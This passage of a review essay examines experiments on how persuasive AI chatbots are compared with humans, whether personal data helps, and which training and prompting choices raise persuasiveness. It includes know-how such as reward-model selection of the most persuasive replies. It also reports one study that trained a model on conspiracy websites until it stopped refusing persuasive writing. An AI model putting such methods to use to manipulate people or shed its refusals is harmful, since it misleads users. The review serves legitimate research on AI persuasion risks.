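One objection to the early comparisons is that the human persuaders had little reason to try. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, therefore offered human persuaders bonuses. They recruited 1,242 Americans for an online quiz, some as quiz takers and others as persuaders. Each quiz taker answered ten two-choice questions, either alone or while chatting with a human or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the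 wrong answer. Quiz takers could also earn a bonus for accuracy.

Quiz takers gave the answer that Claude wanted 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude was better at both helping and misleading people:

| Quiz takers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% |
| With a human arguing for the right answer | 78.0% |
| With Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |
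| With a human arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| With Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

When arguing for wrong answers, Claude lowered accuracy by about 15 points and humans lowered it by about 8.

Claude's lead began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question during the quiz, which would leave roughly 4 points by the tenth. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of Claude's false claims, they followed it less often, whereas confidently rejecting a human's false claim made no clear difference. An assistant that people use every day might lose their trust in the same way, but only if they can tell when it is wrong, which is easier with trivia than with the likely effects of a tax.

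The researchers then tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and found that it was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the first experiment, although it was better at misleading people. This comparison is weaker because they did not randomly assign people to either DeepSeek or a human. An earlier version of the paper, by Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), had the more sweeping title *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*.

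The human persuaders may still not have tried very hard. Fifty of the 354 could win £10, so the average persuader could expect to earn about £1.40 on top of a £5 fee. They wrote about 14 words per question, while Claude wrote about 70.

### The same arguments for AI, humans and a text

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), from the German economic research institute ZEW, describes an experiment in which AI and human persuaders had the same list of arguments. Americans rated on a seven-point scale whether the US should admit fewer immigrants. Some then chatted with GPT-4o, and others with a person from the opposing side who could earn $1 for changing their opinion. Both persuaders tried to move people towards the middle of the scale. A third group only read the list.

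Walter found no significant difference between the three. With about 280 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an advantage of 0.15 SD, so it does not establish that they were equally persuasive. It also had no control group, so some of the apparent moderation in all three groups could have happened without any persuasion. Walter had excluded everyone who started at the midpoint, and people who answer carelessly at one extreme can only move towards the middle the next time. This effect would not favour one group over another.

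People enjoyed talking to the AI more and felt that it addressed their concerns better, but neither seemed to make it more persuasive. The AI chats contained a median of five arguments, compared with three in the human chats. Within the AI chats, the more arguments there were, the less people moved towards the middle. Walter suggests that the extra arguments added little new information and may have put people off. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o kept producing arguments because people remained unconvinced.

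### AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues gave human persuaders a much better chance in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three experiments between October 2025 and 2026, people in an online panel rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, before and after a typed conversation that typically lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a human persuader, an AI persuader, or an AI that talked about something unrelated to politics, and did not tell them whether their partner was human.

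The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, with instructions to persuade by supplying information. They faced these groups:

| Human persuaders | Background and preparation | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Ordinary members of an online panel | 8.2 points |
| 87 selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 points |
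| 56 elite debaters | World championship debaters, with about 1.5 hours of practice conversations | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations, and a week to prepare the issues | 5.9 points |

The canvassers earned £140 an hour and could win prizes. Incentives for experts included £1,000 bonuses, and experts could choose their issues and research them in advance.

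The canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points compared with the control group, while AI moved it by nearly twice as much. Selection and expertise seem to have helped the human persuaders, since the debaters and tournament winners came closer to matching AI than the random laypeople did.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that any individual debater could beat the AI. Persuasiveness varied so little between debaters that the researchers instead used a larger estimate from all the human groups, a standard deviation (SD) of 0.7 points. Even on that estimate, a debater two SDs above average would be only 1.4 points more persuasive than a typical one. Each debater held about 18 conversations, too few to measure individual skill precisely, but an expert would have to be extremely unusual to close the 4.6-point gap with the AI.

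In 71% of human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and AI was still 6.0 points ahead of them. These results count against another possible explanation for why the humans lost, which is that they copied the AI's approach of piling up facts when they should have relied on stories or listening.

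#### Coaching the debaters

The debaters had practised before the first experiment, but nobody had told them how persuasive they were. For the second experiment, the researchers gave 43 debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results, and see what the AI would have written at important moments in their conversations.

The coached debaters still trailed AI by 4.1 points. How much the coaching helped is unclear. Their gap was only slightly smaller than the overall gap of 4.6 points, but when Hackenburg and colleagues compared the uncoached debaters only with AI conversations from the same experiment, the gap was 6.0 points, which suggests a larger improvement. Neither comparison is a randomised test of coaching, because the coached and uncoached conversations came from different experiments.

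The debaters could see what the AI did, but they could not type fast enough to do the same. After coaching, they wrote 59 words per message, up from 54, and took longer to write each one.

#### Slowing the AI down

The second experiment also included an AI that had to write at roughly the length and speed of a debater. Software delayed its replies, and the researchers adjusted the requested length each day because the models tended to write more or less than requested.

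| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before reply | Gap behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | None |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points |

Under these limits, the AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. This is evidence against AI having discovered a special psychological technique, because a technique that worked in any short message should still have worked here.

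Over six messages, the unrestricted AI would write about 1,760 words, compared with about 350 for a coached debater. A resident might object to the tram because of its cost, the disruption to shops and the loss of parking. In a 59-word message, a debater might answer one of these objections well. The AI could answer all three in one message, with figures for each.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the important difference is the number of fact-checkable claims, which the restriction cut from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The restriction also lowered people's ratings of the argument's strength and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell about half as much. If the restriction had mainly made the AI seem colder, those two ratings should have fallen more than the others.

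Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations in the first two experiments, the number of claims also predicted persuasiveness, accounting for 89% of the variation in average effect. This analysis used a logarithmic scale, on which going from 10 to 20 claims counts as much as going from 20 to 40. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, human persuaders trailed AI by only 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from 3.0 points behind to 1.1 ahead.

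This is good evidence that volume matters, but it does not show exactly why. The restriction changed length and delay together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of fewer facts from the effect of waiting a minute and a half for each reply, which gives people time to think of counterarguments. More claims might also persuade because each one adds something, because one of them is more likely to suit the listener, or because a long list looks like a strong case. The last explanation would be more worrying, since it would not require the claims to be true. The number of accurate claims in fact predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims.

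Liu and colleagues had a different explanation for Claude's lead in the quiz. They found that Claude used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely", and that these words were associated with greater compliance. But the AI persuaders in the 2026 experiments used fewer such words than the humans did, and adjusting for them did not reduce AI's lead. A confident tone may help with a trivia question that someone has to answer within three minutes, but it does not explain AI's advantage over debaters.

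Walter found that using more arguments was associated with less persuasion, which seems to conflict with the claim-density explanation. The experiment with the restricted AI is stronger evidence here because the researchers controlled how much the AI could write, whereas Walter only observed which chats ended up with more arguments. Walter also found that AI, humans and text were equally persuasive, which may fit the explanation because all three used the same short list of arguments.

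### What a typing contest leaves out

If AI is more persuasive because it produces text quickly, human persuaders might do better when they don't have to type everything. The experiments blocked copying and pasting to prevent the use of AI-written replies, and persuaders could not start typing until their partner had answered. A real campaign could give its volunteers prepared answers to paste in. This might close much of the gap without any AI, though choosing the right answer would still take time.

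Speech would also narrow the difference in speed. A canvasser can say far more than 59 words in 110 seconds, while an AI would need about two minutes to speak 294 words at a normal pace, and the listener could interrupt it. Face-to-face conversation adds body language and rapport, which could help humans further, though Hackenburg and colleagues cite research finding only a small advantage for political video over text.

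In contrast to the typed experiments, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* that AI callers were substantially less effective than human callers at getting borrowers to repay a missed payment. Handing the AI's borrowers over to human callers after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later they had still repaid slightly less of the missed payment than borrowers whom humans had called from the start. The calls date from 2025 or earlier, and newer voice systems may do better. Debt collection also gives AI less opportunity to use its main strength, which is supplying facts. More facts might not help when borrowers already know that they owe the money, and a caller may instead need to make them feel obliged to pay.

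In the fourth of Hackenburg and colleagues' text-based experiments, AI raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did. However, most of the change the experiments produced in political opinions had faded when the researchers checked months later.

The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, so they lacked the trust that a friend or family doctor starts with, as did the chatbot. Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians did not take part, and some of them might be more persuasive than debaters, who normally try to convince judges rather than the person they are arguing with. The canvassers' results make it less likely that practical experience alone would be enough, but there were only 19 canvassers, and they were used to talking.

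The listeners had chosen to take part and earned about £12 an hour. The AI's lead held in their first session and in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, so it does not seem to depend on experienced survey-takers or on one kind of person. However, the payment removed one of a canvasser's hardest tasks, getting a busy person to stop and talk. It may also have made people more patient with the AI's 294-word messages. Someone texting on a bus might stop reading after two sentences, in which case a debater's 59-word message could work better.

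## Experiments that test whether personal data makes AI more persuasive

A chatbot that knows someone's age, politics or values might persuade them better than the same chatbot without that information. To test this, an experiment has to compare the two and keep everything else the same. Many experiments instead compare a personalised AI with a human, a message deliberately mismatched to the person, or no message, which can make personal data look more useful than it is.

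Suppose that in the tram town a human volunteer moves opinion by 4 points, a chatbot without personal data by 6, and the same chatbot with personal data by 6.5. The personalised chatbot beats the volunteer by 2.5 points, but only 0.5 of those points come from using the data.

### Texts matched to personality

Some of the first evidence that personalization makes AI more persuasive comes from *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had GPT-3 and ChatGPT write advertisements and political appeals for people with particular traits, using prompts as simple as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". Across seven experiments with 1,788 people, they tested 33 effects of matching a text to a person. Thirty went in the expected direction, and 20 were statistically significant. Matching worked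 most consistently for openness and extraversion, and had no clear effect for agreeableness.

In most of these experiments, people compared or rated texts written for different personalities. Only the last experiment included untailored advertisements. The others have the same weakness as the cosmetics campaign, which compared matching advertisements only with mismatched ones.

For that experiment, Matz and colleagues invited back 297 people whose personality scores they already had. ChatGPT wrote each person one advertisement for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike trainers, both tailored to the trait on which that person scored furthest from average. For people low in conscientiousness, it wrote about sleeping in and ignoring schedules. Everyone also saw a generic advertisement for each product.

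When the researchers looked only at the first Rome advertisement each person saw, people who saw a personalised one rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale and were willing to spend $117 more on the trip. When they compared each person's responses to both advertisements, the gains were about half as large, at 0.24 points and $58. The differences for the trainers also favoured personalisation, but could be due to chance.

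The Rome result is evidence that personal data can make a text more persuasive. However, people only said how much they would pay, using a slider that went up to $2,000, and nobody bought a trip, so the dollar amounts probably don't predict sales well.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, did something similar with political advertisements in the UK. They had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite real Facebook advertisements in one version for people high in openness and another for people low in it. About 800 people rated GPT-3's versions and another 800 rated ChatGPT's. People found ChatGPT's versions slightly more persuasive when the versions matched their own level of openness, but for GPT-3's versions the effect was too small to rule out chance. The experiment had no neutral rewrite, so it can't show whether a match made the advertisements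 more persuasive or a mismatch made them less so.

Simchon and colleagues calculate that matching could persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000. But they count people as persuaded when their rating of the advertisement passes the midpoint of a five-point scale. Someone could rate an advertisement 4 out of 5 for persuasiveness because they already agreed with it.

### What the GPT-4 debates compared

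*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* is the source of a much-quoted figure for personalised AI, an 81.2% rise in the odds of agreement. Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 online for ten minutes, on subjects such as school uniforms. They randomly assigned which side each person argued and whether the opponent saw the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. People rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

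The 81.2% compares GPT-4 that had personal data with *human* opponents that had none:

| Opponent | Change in odds of greater agreement with the opponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human without personal data | Baseline | |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

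The figure therefore combines the effects of replacing a human with GPT-4 and of giving GPT-4 the data. Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the data. The ratio is 1.812/1.219, or about 1.49, so the data raised the odds by an estimated 49%. The 95% interval runs from a 2.9% fall to a 127.6% rise, so GPT-4 might have done just as well without the data.

The paper originally reported this last comparison as statistically significant, with a P value of 0.04, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) explained in *Author Correction* that they had miscalculated the value, which should have been 0.07. They now write that they "cannot conclusively establish" from this comparison that personal data gave GPT-4 an additional advantage.

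Despite the correction, the personal data may still have made the AI more persuasive. A 49% rise in the odds would be large if real, and with only 150 debates in each condition, the experiment could easily have failed to confirm it.

The researchers also chose at random which side each person had to argue for. In every condition except personalised GPT-4, people tended to end up closer to that side. The experiment may therefore partly measure how well an opponent stops people from persuading themselves.

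Later papers often make the result sound stronger than it is. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, a 2024 preprint by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, had already reported similar figures, with a rise of 81.7% when GPT-4 had the data and a non-significant rise of 21.3% when it did not. From this, the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) inferred that personalisation was "crucial to the model's performance". That does not follow, because the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one could easily be due to chance.

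Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, write that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human in roughly two-thirds of trials. The actual figure is 64.4%, which excludes cases where GPT-4 and the human were equally persuasive.

### Large experiments that found little or no gain

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether personal data makes GPT-4's political messages more persuasive. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, such as their age, religion, occupation and party. Most of them then read a 200-word message by GPT-4 on one of four political issues. GPT-4 wrote some messages with no personal data, some with between one and nine correct facts about the reader, and some with incorrect facts. The researchers told GPT-4 to fit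 its argument to the facts without mentioning them.

The table gives the change in opinion, in points, compared with people who read no message:

| Issue | Correct facts | No facts | Incorrect facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

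On average, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, though the difference could be due to chance. The reported figures imply a 95% interval from roughly 3.6 points worse to 0.9 points better, so a gain of several points from this kind of data seems unlikely. Giving GPT-4 more facts did not clearly help either, since messages based on nine facts worked about as well as messages based on one.

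Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments on these issues may appeal to almost everybody. If so, GPT-4 could only tailor a message by replacing a strong argument with a weaker one that seemed to suit the reader. GPT-4's messages may also have relied on stereotypes of what, say, older Democrats believe, and so put off real older Democrats.

Argyle and colleagues also found no clear difference between tailored and generic messages, though they could have missed a gain of less than 2 points.

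Both of these results concern fixed messages. Hackenburg and colleagues tested personal data in conversation, and did so in three ways:

- They added the participant's starting opinion, and the participant's own explanation of it, to the model's prompt.
- They trained models further on past conversations together with the participants' opinions, their explanations, and nine facts such as age, gender and party.
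- They trained a second model to predict, from all of this data, which of several possible replies would persuade the participant most. The chatbot then sent that reply.

Across all methods and experiments, personalisation added an average of 0.43 points out of 100 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The gain is probably real, but it is small. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over simply telling it to be persuasive. At the earlier estimate of 0.30 points per fact-checkable claim, personalisation added about as much as one or two extra claims would.

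A campaign that already holds such data could add it to a prompt for almost nothing, so even a small gain might justify using it. Buying data on millions of voters, as Cambridge Analytica did, would be much harder to justify for a gain of 0.43 points.

The election experiments by Lin and colleagues, in which chatbots argued for candidates, show why it matters to compare personalised chatbots with generic ones. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports that a retrospective analysis of conversations from three of those experiments identified personalisation as the chatbots' most effective strategy. When a fourth experiment included a chatbot that did not personalise its answers, there was no significant difference between it and the one that did.

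### Wrong, irrelevant and relevant data

In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, messages based on incorrect personal data were half as persuasive as generic messages, a statistically significant difference.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, found a similar problem with appeals for charity. In two experiments with about 650 people each, participants saw six social media posts asking for donations, some written by GPT-4.5 and others by people. Some posts were generic, some suited the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some suited a very different person. Participants rated the posts and could keep a real 10-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

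False personalisation made posts less persuasive in the first experiment, and accurate personalisation made them more persuasive in the second. Each effect appeared in only one experiment, which is a reason for caution about both. The false profiles were also extreme. An older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. A chatbot that guessed his traits from his messages would probably get some right, and its mistakes might reduce its persuasiveness less.

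Correct personal data may not make AI more persuasive if it has little to do with the decision. Yazan and colleagues had 407 people read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier and experts who wanted to set aside money for the project's risks. GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts, using the same prepared arguments with everyone. It told some people that it would explain the issue in terms of their work, studies or hobbies, and then used analogies from these. With some, it also added praise and emojis.

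The plain version, with neither analogies nor praise, was the most persuasive, meaning that it changed people's confidence in the experts the most. Personal analogies or warmth alone made GPT-5.4 less persuasive, but the two together did not. Which version people saw made no detectable difference to whether they approved the money. An analogy from gardening might make a flood budget easier for a gardener to follow, but it would not give the gardener another reason to reject it.

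Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found a much larger effect when an AI used personal data in the argument itself. They asked 240 people to rank three anonymised drug companies as investments, discuss them with an AI, and then rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had chosen in advance. For half the people, it adapted its writing style to their personality. Separately, for half the people, it framed its arguments to fit their demographic details and values. The evidence and the recommendation did not depend on either kind of tailoring.

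With tailored arguments, 59.2% of people reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% without them. Tailoring the arguments also roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's recommendation (95% interval 1.23 to 3.38 times). Adapting the style had no reliable effect.

This is a clean comparison because the researchers changed one kind of personalisation at a time and kept the evidence the same. But only 120 people received tailored arguments, so the true effect could be much smaller. The shares were also similarly good investments, and people had probably never thought about them before. It is easy to swap two unfamiliar companies in a ranking, whereas someone's view on immigration may be tied to many of their other beliefs.

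The result is still worrying, because an adviser would normally use a client's values to decide what to recommend. This AI instead used people's values to defend a ranking that the researchers had assigned without considering those values, and it would presumably have used the same values to defend the opposite ranking. People noticed the personalisation and felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as more or less trustworthy or correct.

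### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from studies comparing personalised AI with different baselines. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, for example, messages based on correct personal facts were 55% more persuasive than messages based on incorrect ones, but 22% less persuasive than generic messages. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a researcher who left out the generic messages would have seen a hint that personal data helps.

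In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o each participant's answers to a questionnaire about moral values such as fairness and loyalty, and told it to use these values to argue for transgender rights. Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations compared with people who had no conversation, depending on the measure and the statistical model. The study had no other comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of matching people's values from the effect of having a persuasive conversation at all.

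They did find that people's opinions changed more when GPT-4o's arguments matched their values more closely, but they hadn't randomly assigned how close the match would be. A participant who talks readily about fairness gives GPT-4o more chances to make arguments about fairness, and might also be easier to persuade.

Weak comparisons can't explain everything, since the Rome advertisements and the investment discussions both did better than untailored versions.

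#### Rated persuasiveness and changed opinions

In most of the experiments on personality, people rated how persuasive a text was, whereas the large political experiments measured whether opinions changed. A text that fits someone's tastes could easily get a higher rating without changing their mind.

In an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, readers of correctly tailored messages were about 4 percentage points more likely to say that the message would persuade someone somewhat similar to themselves, but their own opinions changed no more than those of people who read generic messages. In one of Matz and colleagues' experiments, each person saw only one version of an advertisement and one version of a political speech. Matching the version to the person improved ratings of both, but had no clear effect on how much people would pay or donate.

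Simchon and colleagues defend using ratings by citing a review that found a correlation of 0.41 between rated persuasiveness and people's attitudes or intentions. Ratings therefore account for about 17% of the variation in those outcomes (0.41²), so they are informative but can't replace measuring opinions. Ratings can also miss an effect, as when Rahman and colleagues found a large change in decisions but no detectable change in how people rated the AI.

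#### Simple facts and detailed profiles

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who worked on the Rome advertisements, argued in a letter that Hackenburg and Margetts should have expected no gain from the personal data they used. In their view, facts such as age and occupation reveal too little about what persuades a person, and an AI needs richer information about the person's psychology.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, call this argument puzzling because decades of research connect party, race, age and gender with political attitudes. They add that campaigns can get this kind of data, unlike most psychological data. But they agree that their result does not rule out a gain from other data or better methods.

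The later conversation experiments count somewhat against Teeny and Matz's argument. Hackenburg and colleagues gained less than a point from using people's own explanations of their opinions, even though those explanations are very relevant to changing the opinions. Detailed profiles can also be hard to use. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT several traits at once, it tended to write one sentence for each, so they used a single trait instead.

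The investment experiment fits the idea that the relevance of the data matters more than the amount. Someone's values could affect which investment risks they would accept, whereas their hobbies have little to do with a flood budget. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments also differed in their subjects, instructions and measures.

#### Conversations that adapt without stored data

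The chatbot that argued with Denise about the tram tax didn't need a profile to learn about her parking problem, because she mentioned it herself. A profile would only have added details she wouldn't have mentioned, or let the chatbot bring up the parking problem a few minutes sooner.

This could explain why personal data added so little in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, and why it may have helped GPT-4 more in Salvi and colleagues' debates. People in those debates argued for sides they had not chosen, so their messages revealed less about their own views. GPT-4 also had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had little room to find out what mattered to its opponent.

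But this explanation does not work for fixed messages. GPT-4 could not learn about Hackenburg and Margetts' readers as they read, so personal data should have helped more there than in conversation, yet it had no detectable benefit. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that good political arguments appeal to most people, which seems a more likely explanation for that experiment. Holidays are different because some people prefer a quiet weekend and others a lively one.

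Together, the experiments suggest that simple personal data adds little to AI persuasion about politics, especially when the AI can already converse. Larger gains seem more likely for personal choices that depend on someone's tastes or circumstances, but the evidence comes from much smaller experiments.

### What a decisive experiment would need

A better experiment would use one model and randomly assign people to versions of it that differ only in what they know and what they are told to do with it:

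| Version | What comparing it with the others would show |
|---|---|
| No data, told to persuade | How persuasive the model already is |
| No data, told to adapt to the person | Whether the instruction helps without any data |
| Correct data, told to adapt to the person | What the data adds to the instruction |
| Somebody else's data, told to adapt to the person | Whether the data has to be correct |

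The second version matters because telling a chatbot to adapt can by itself make it friendlier or pushier, as may have happened in the heart-rate experiment. Testing all four versions both as fixed messages and as conversations would show whether stored data matters less when people can reply. Some participants could give only their age, gender and party, while others also answer questions about their values and their reasons for holding an opinion.

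Researchers would need to measure participants' opinions before and after the AI tries to persuade them, and also observe a decision that requires them to give something up. They could also ask for ratings, to see when these match the changes in opinion.

The experiment would also have to be very large. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain, each group needs roughly 15.7 × (SD/gain)² people. Suppose that opinions have an SD of 20 points once the researchers have accounted for where each person started. The number of people needed in each group would then be:

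| True gain from the data | People per group |
|---|---|
| 3 points | about 700 |
| 1 point | about 6,300 |
| 0.43 points | about 34,000 |

An experiment with a few hundred people could therefore detect a large gain, but could not distinguish a small one from none.

Finally, the data should resemble what companies hold. Apart from the deliberately false profiles, these experiments mostly used answers that people had just given about themselves. An assistant in everyday use would rely partly on guesses, which are often wrong, but it might also have stored something much more personal, such as a user's fear of failing in their career. None of these experiments tested whether an AI could persuade people by exploiting a fear like that. Such a test would be hard to run ethically, but researchers could start with a low-stakes choice and tell participants afterwards exactly how the AI had used their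 data.

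## What makes some AI systems more persuasive than others

Personal data made chatbots only slightly more persuasive in the largest experiments. How a developer trains a model, and what an operator tells it to do, made more difference. In their experiments of December 2024 to May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested several such choices:

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
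| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 |
| Picking replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.32 |
| Picking replies with a reward model (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| Training on persuasive conversations (open models) | 0.26, possibly chance |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |

An open model is one that anyone can download and modify. The average conversation in these experiments moved opinion by 9.4 points. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and some results look different for newer ones.

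### Model size

Bigger models might be more persuasive because they know more and write better. This is hard to test with commercial models because each company post-trains its models in its own undisclosed way. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave open models of very different sizes the same post-training, on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for general training added 1.83 points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). With commercial models included, the figure was 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13). The largest open model had used about 5,000 times as much computing power as the smallest, so on this trend their effects would differ by only about 7 points.

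Among commercial models alone, size had no clear effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points. Grok 3, which probably took about 12 times as much computing power to train, moved it by 9.1 points.

An earlier version of GPT-4o, from August 2024, scored only 8.6 points. The two versions are probably the same size, so the difference presumably comes from OpenAI's later post-training. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, which is more than the 3.2 points the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI may not have intended this, since training that makes a chatbot more informative or pleasant could also make it more persuasive.

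### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. One method was to fine-tune open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This had no clear effect. One possible reason is that some of those conversations succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade, in which case the chatbot's replies contained little worth imitating.

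The other method used a reward model, a second AI system that scores the chatbot's possible replies. It worked like this:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, along with the person's opinion before and after.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to some point and predict how much the person's opinion would change.
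3. In each new conversation, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies to the person's latest message.
4. The reward model scored every reply, and the person saw only the one with the highest score.
5. When the person answered, the chatbot wrote a new set of replies.

Suppose Denise, the tram town's night-shift worker, writes that £60 a year is a lot for her. One candidate reply might explain that she can pay monthly, another might compare the tax with her parking costs, and a third might tell a story about a nurse. If the reward model predicts that these would move her support by 3, 5 and 1 points, she sees the one about parking. This selection does not train the chatbot. It writes the same kinds of replies as before, but people see only the ones the reward model scores highest.

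Using a reward model to choose among 12 candidate replies raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar. If all 12 replies would move a user by about 4 points, choosing among them makes little difference. Every candidate in these experiments followed the same prompt, so the method might work better if the candidates used different strategies.

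#### A 2026 study of training stages

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about fine-tuning. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B already modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasively, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments. In the last stage, called preference optimisation, they trained it to favour whichever of two arguments for the same claim had changed opinions more.

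The researchers randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts from one of these stages, from GPT-4, or from a neutral source:

| Source of the texts | Average shift on the study's agreement scale |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Model trained on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| The same model, then fine-tuned on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same model, then given preference optimisation | 0.185 |
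| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased the shift by 0.30 SD, and preference optimisation had no detectable further effect. But the baseline was weak, because it was a model trained on conspiracy websites. Fine-tuning on ordinary arguments may have repaired some of the damage that this training did to the model's writing, and no group read texts from a model without the conspiracy training.

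The result for GPT-4 is also odd, because its messages clearly moved opinion in other experiments. Dalmiere and colleagues estimate in a supplementary analysis that GPT-4 beat the neutral text among people with low, medium and high initial agreement, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly identical averages. They did not register their analysis plan in advance. The study is reasonable evidence that a small team can make a small model more persuasive, but weak evidence about which kind of training works best.

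### Facts, stories and claim density

An operator who can't train a model can still make it more persuasive by changing its prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The basic prompt, which only instructed the model to be as persuasive as it could, moved opinion by 8.3 points. A prompt to provide plenty of facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. None of the other prompts, including one for storytelling, did as well. Two did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which ties the policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins with extended listening.

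Prompts that produced more fact-checkable claims also tended to persuade more. The correlation between claim density and persuasion was 0.77, but with only eight prompts, the 95% interval is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99. Across all combinations of model, training and prompt, claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness.

This doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, since a prompt for facts may also make a model sound more confident or organised. The later experiment that slowed an AI to a debater's pace is better evidence that volume matters. In the same project, Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion tracked the number of claims more closely than the number of words, so padding probably doesn't help much.

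Claim density explains only a small part of the reward model's 2.32-point gain, however. The reward model added an average of 1.15 claims to the open models' conversations, which accounts for about 0.35 points at 0.30 points per claim. The rest presumably came from choosing better arguments or better wording.

### Commercial models from 2025

The advantage of the facts prompt did not hold up across newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people. The topics were a $15 minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the second experiment, in November 2025, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. The chatbot received either a plain instruction to persuade or the facts prompt that Hackenburg and colleagues had used.

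The table shows the effect on whether people supported the policy, in percentage points:

| Model | Plain prompt | Facts prompt | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
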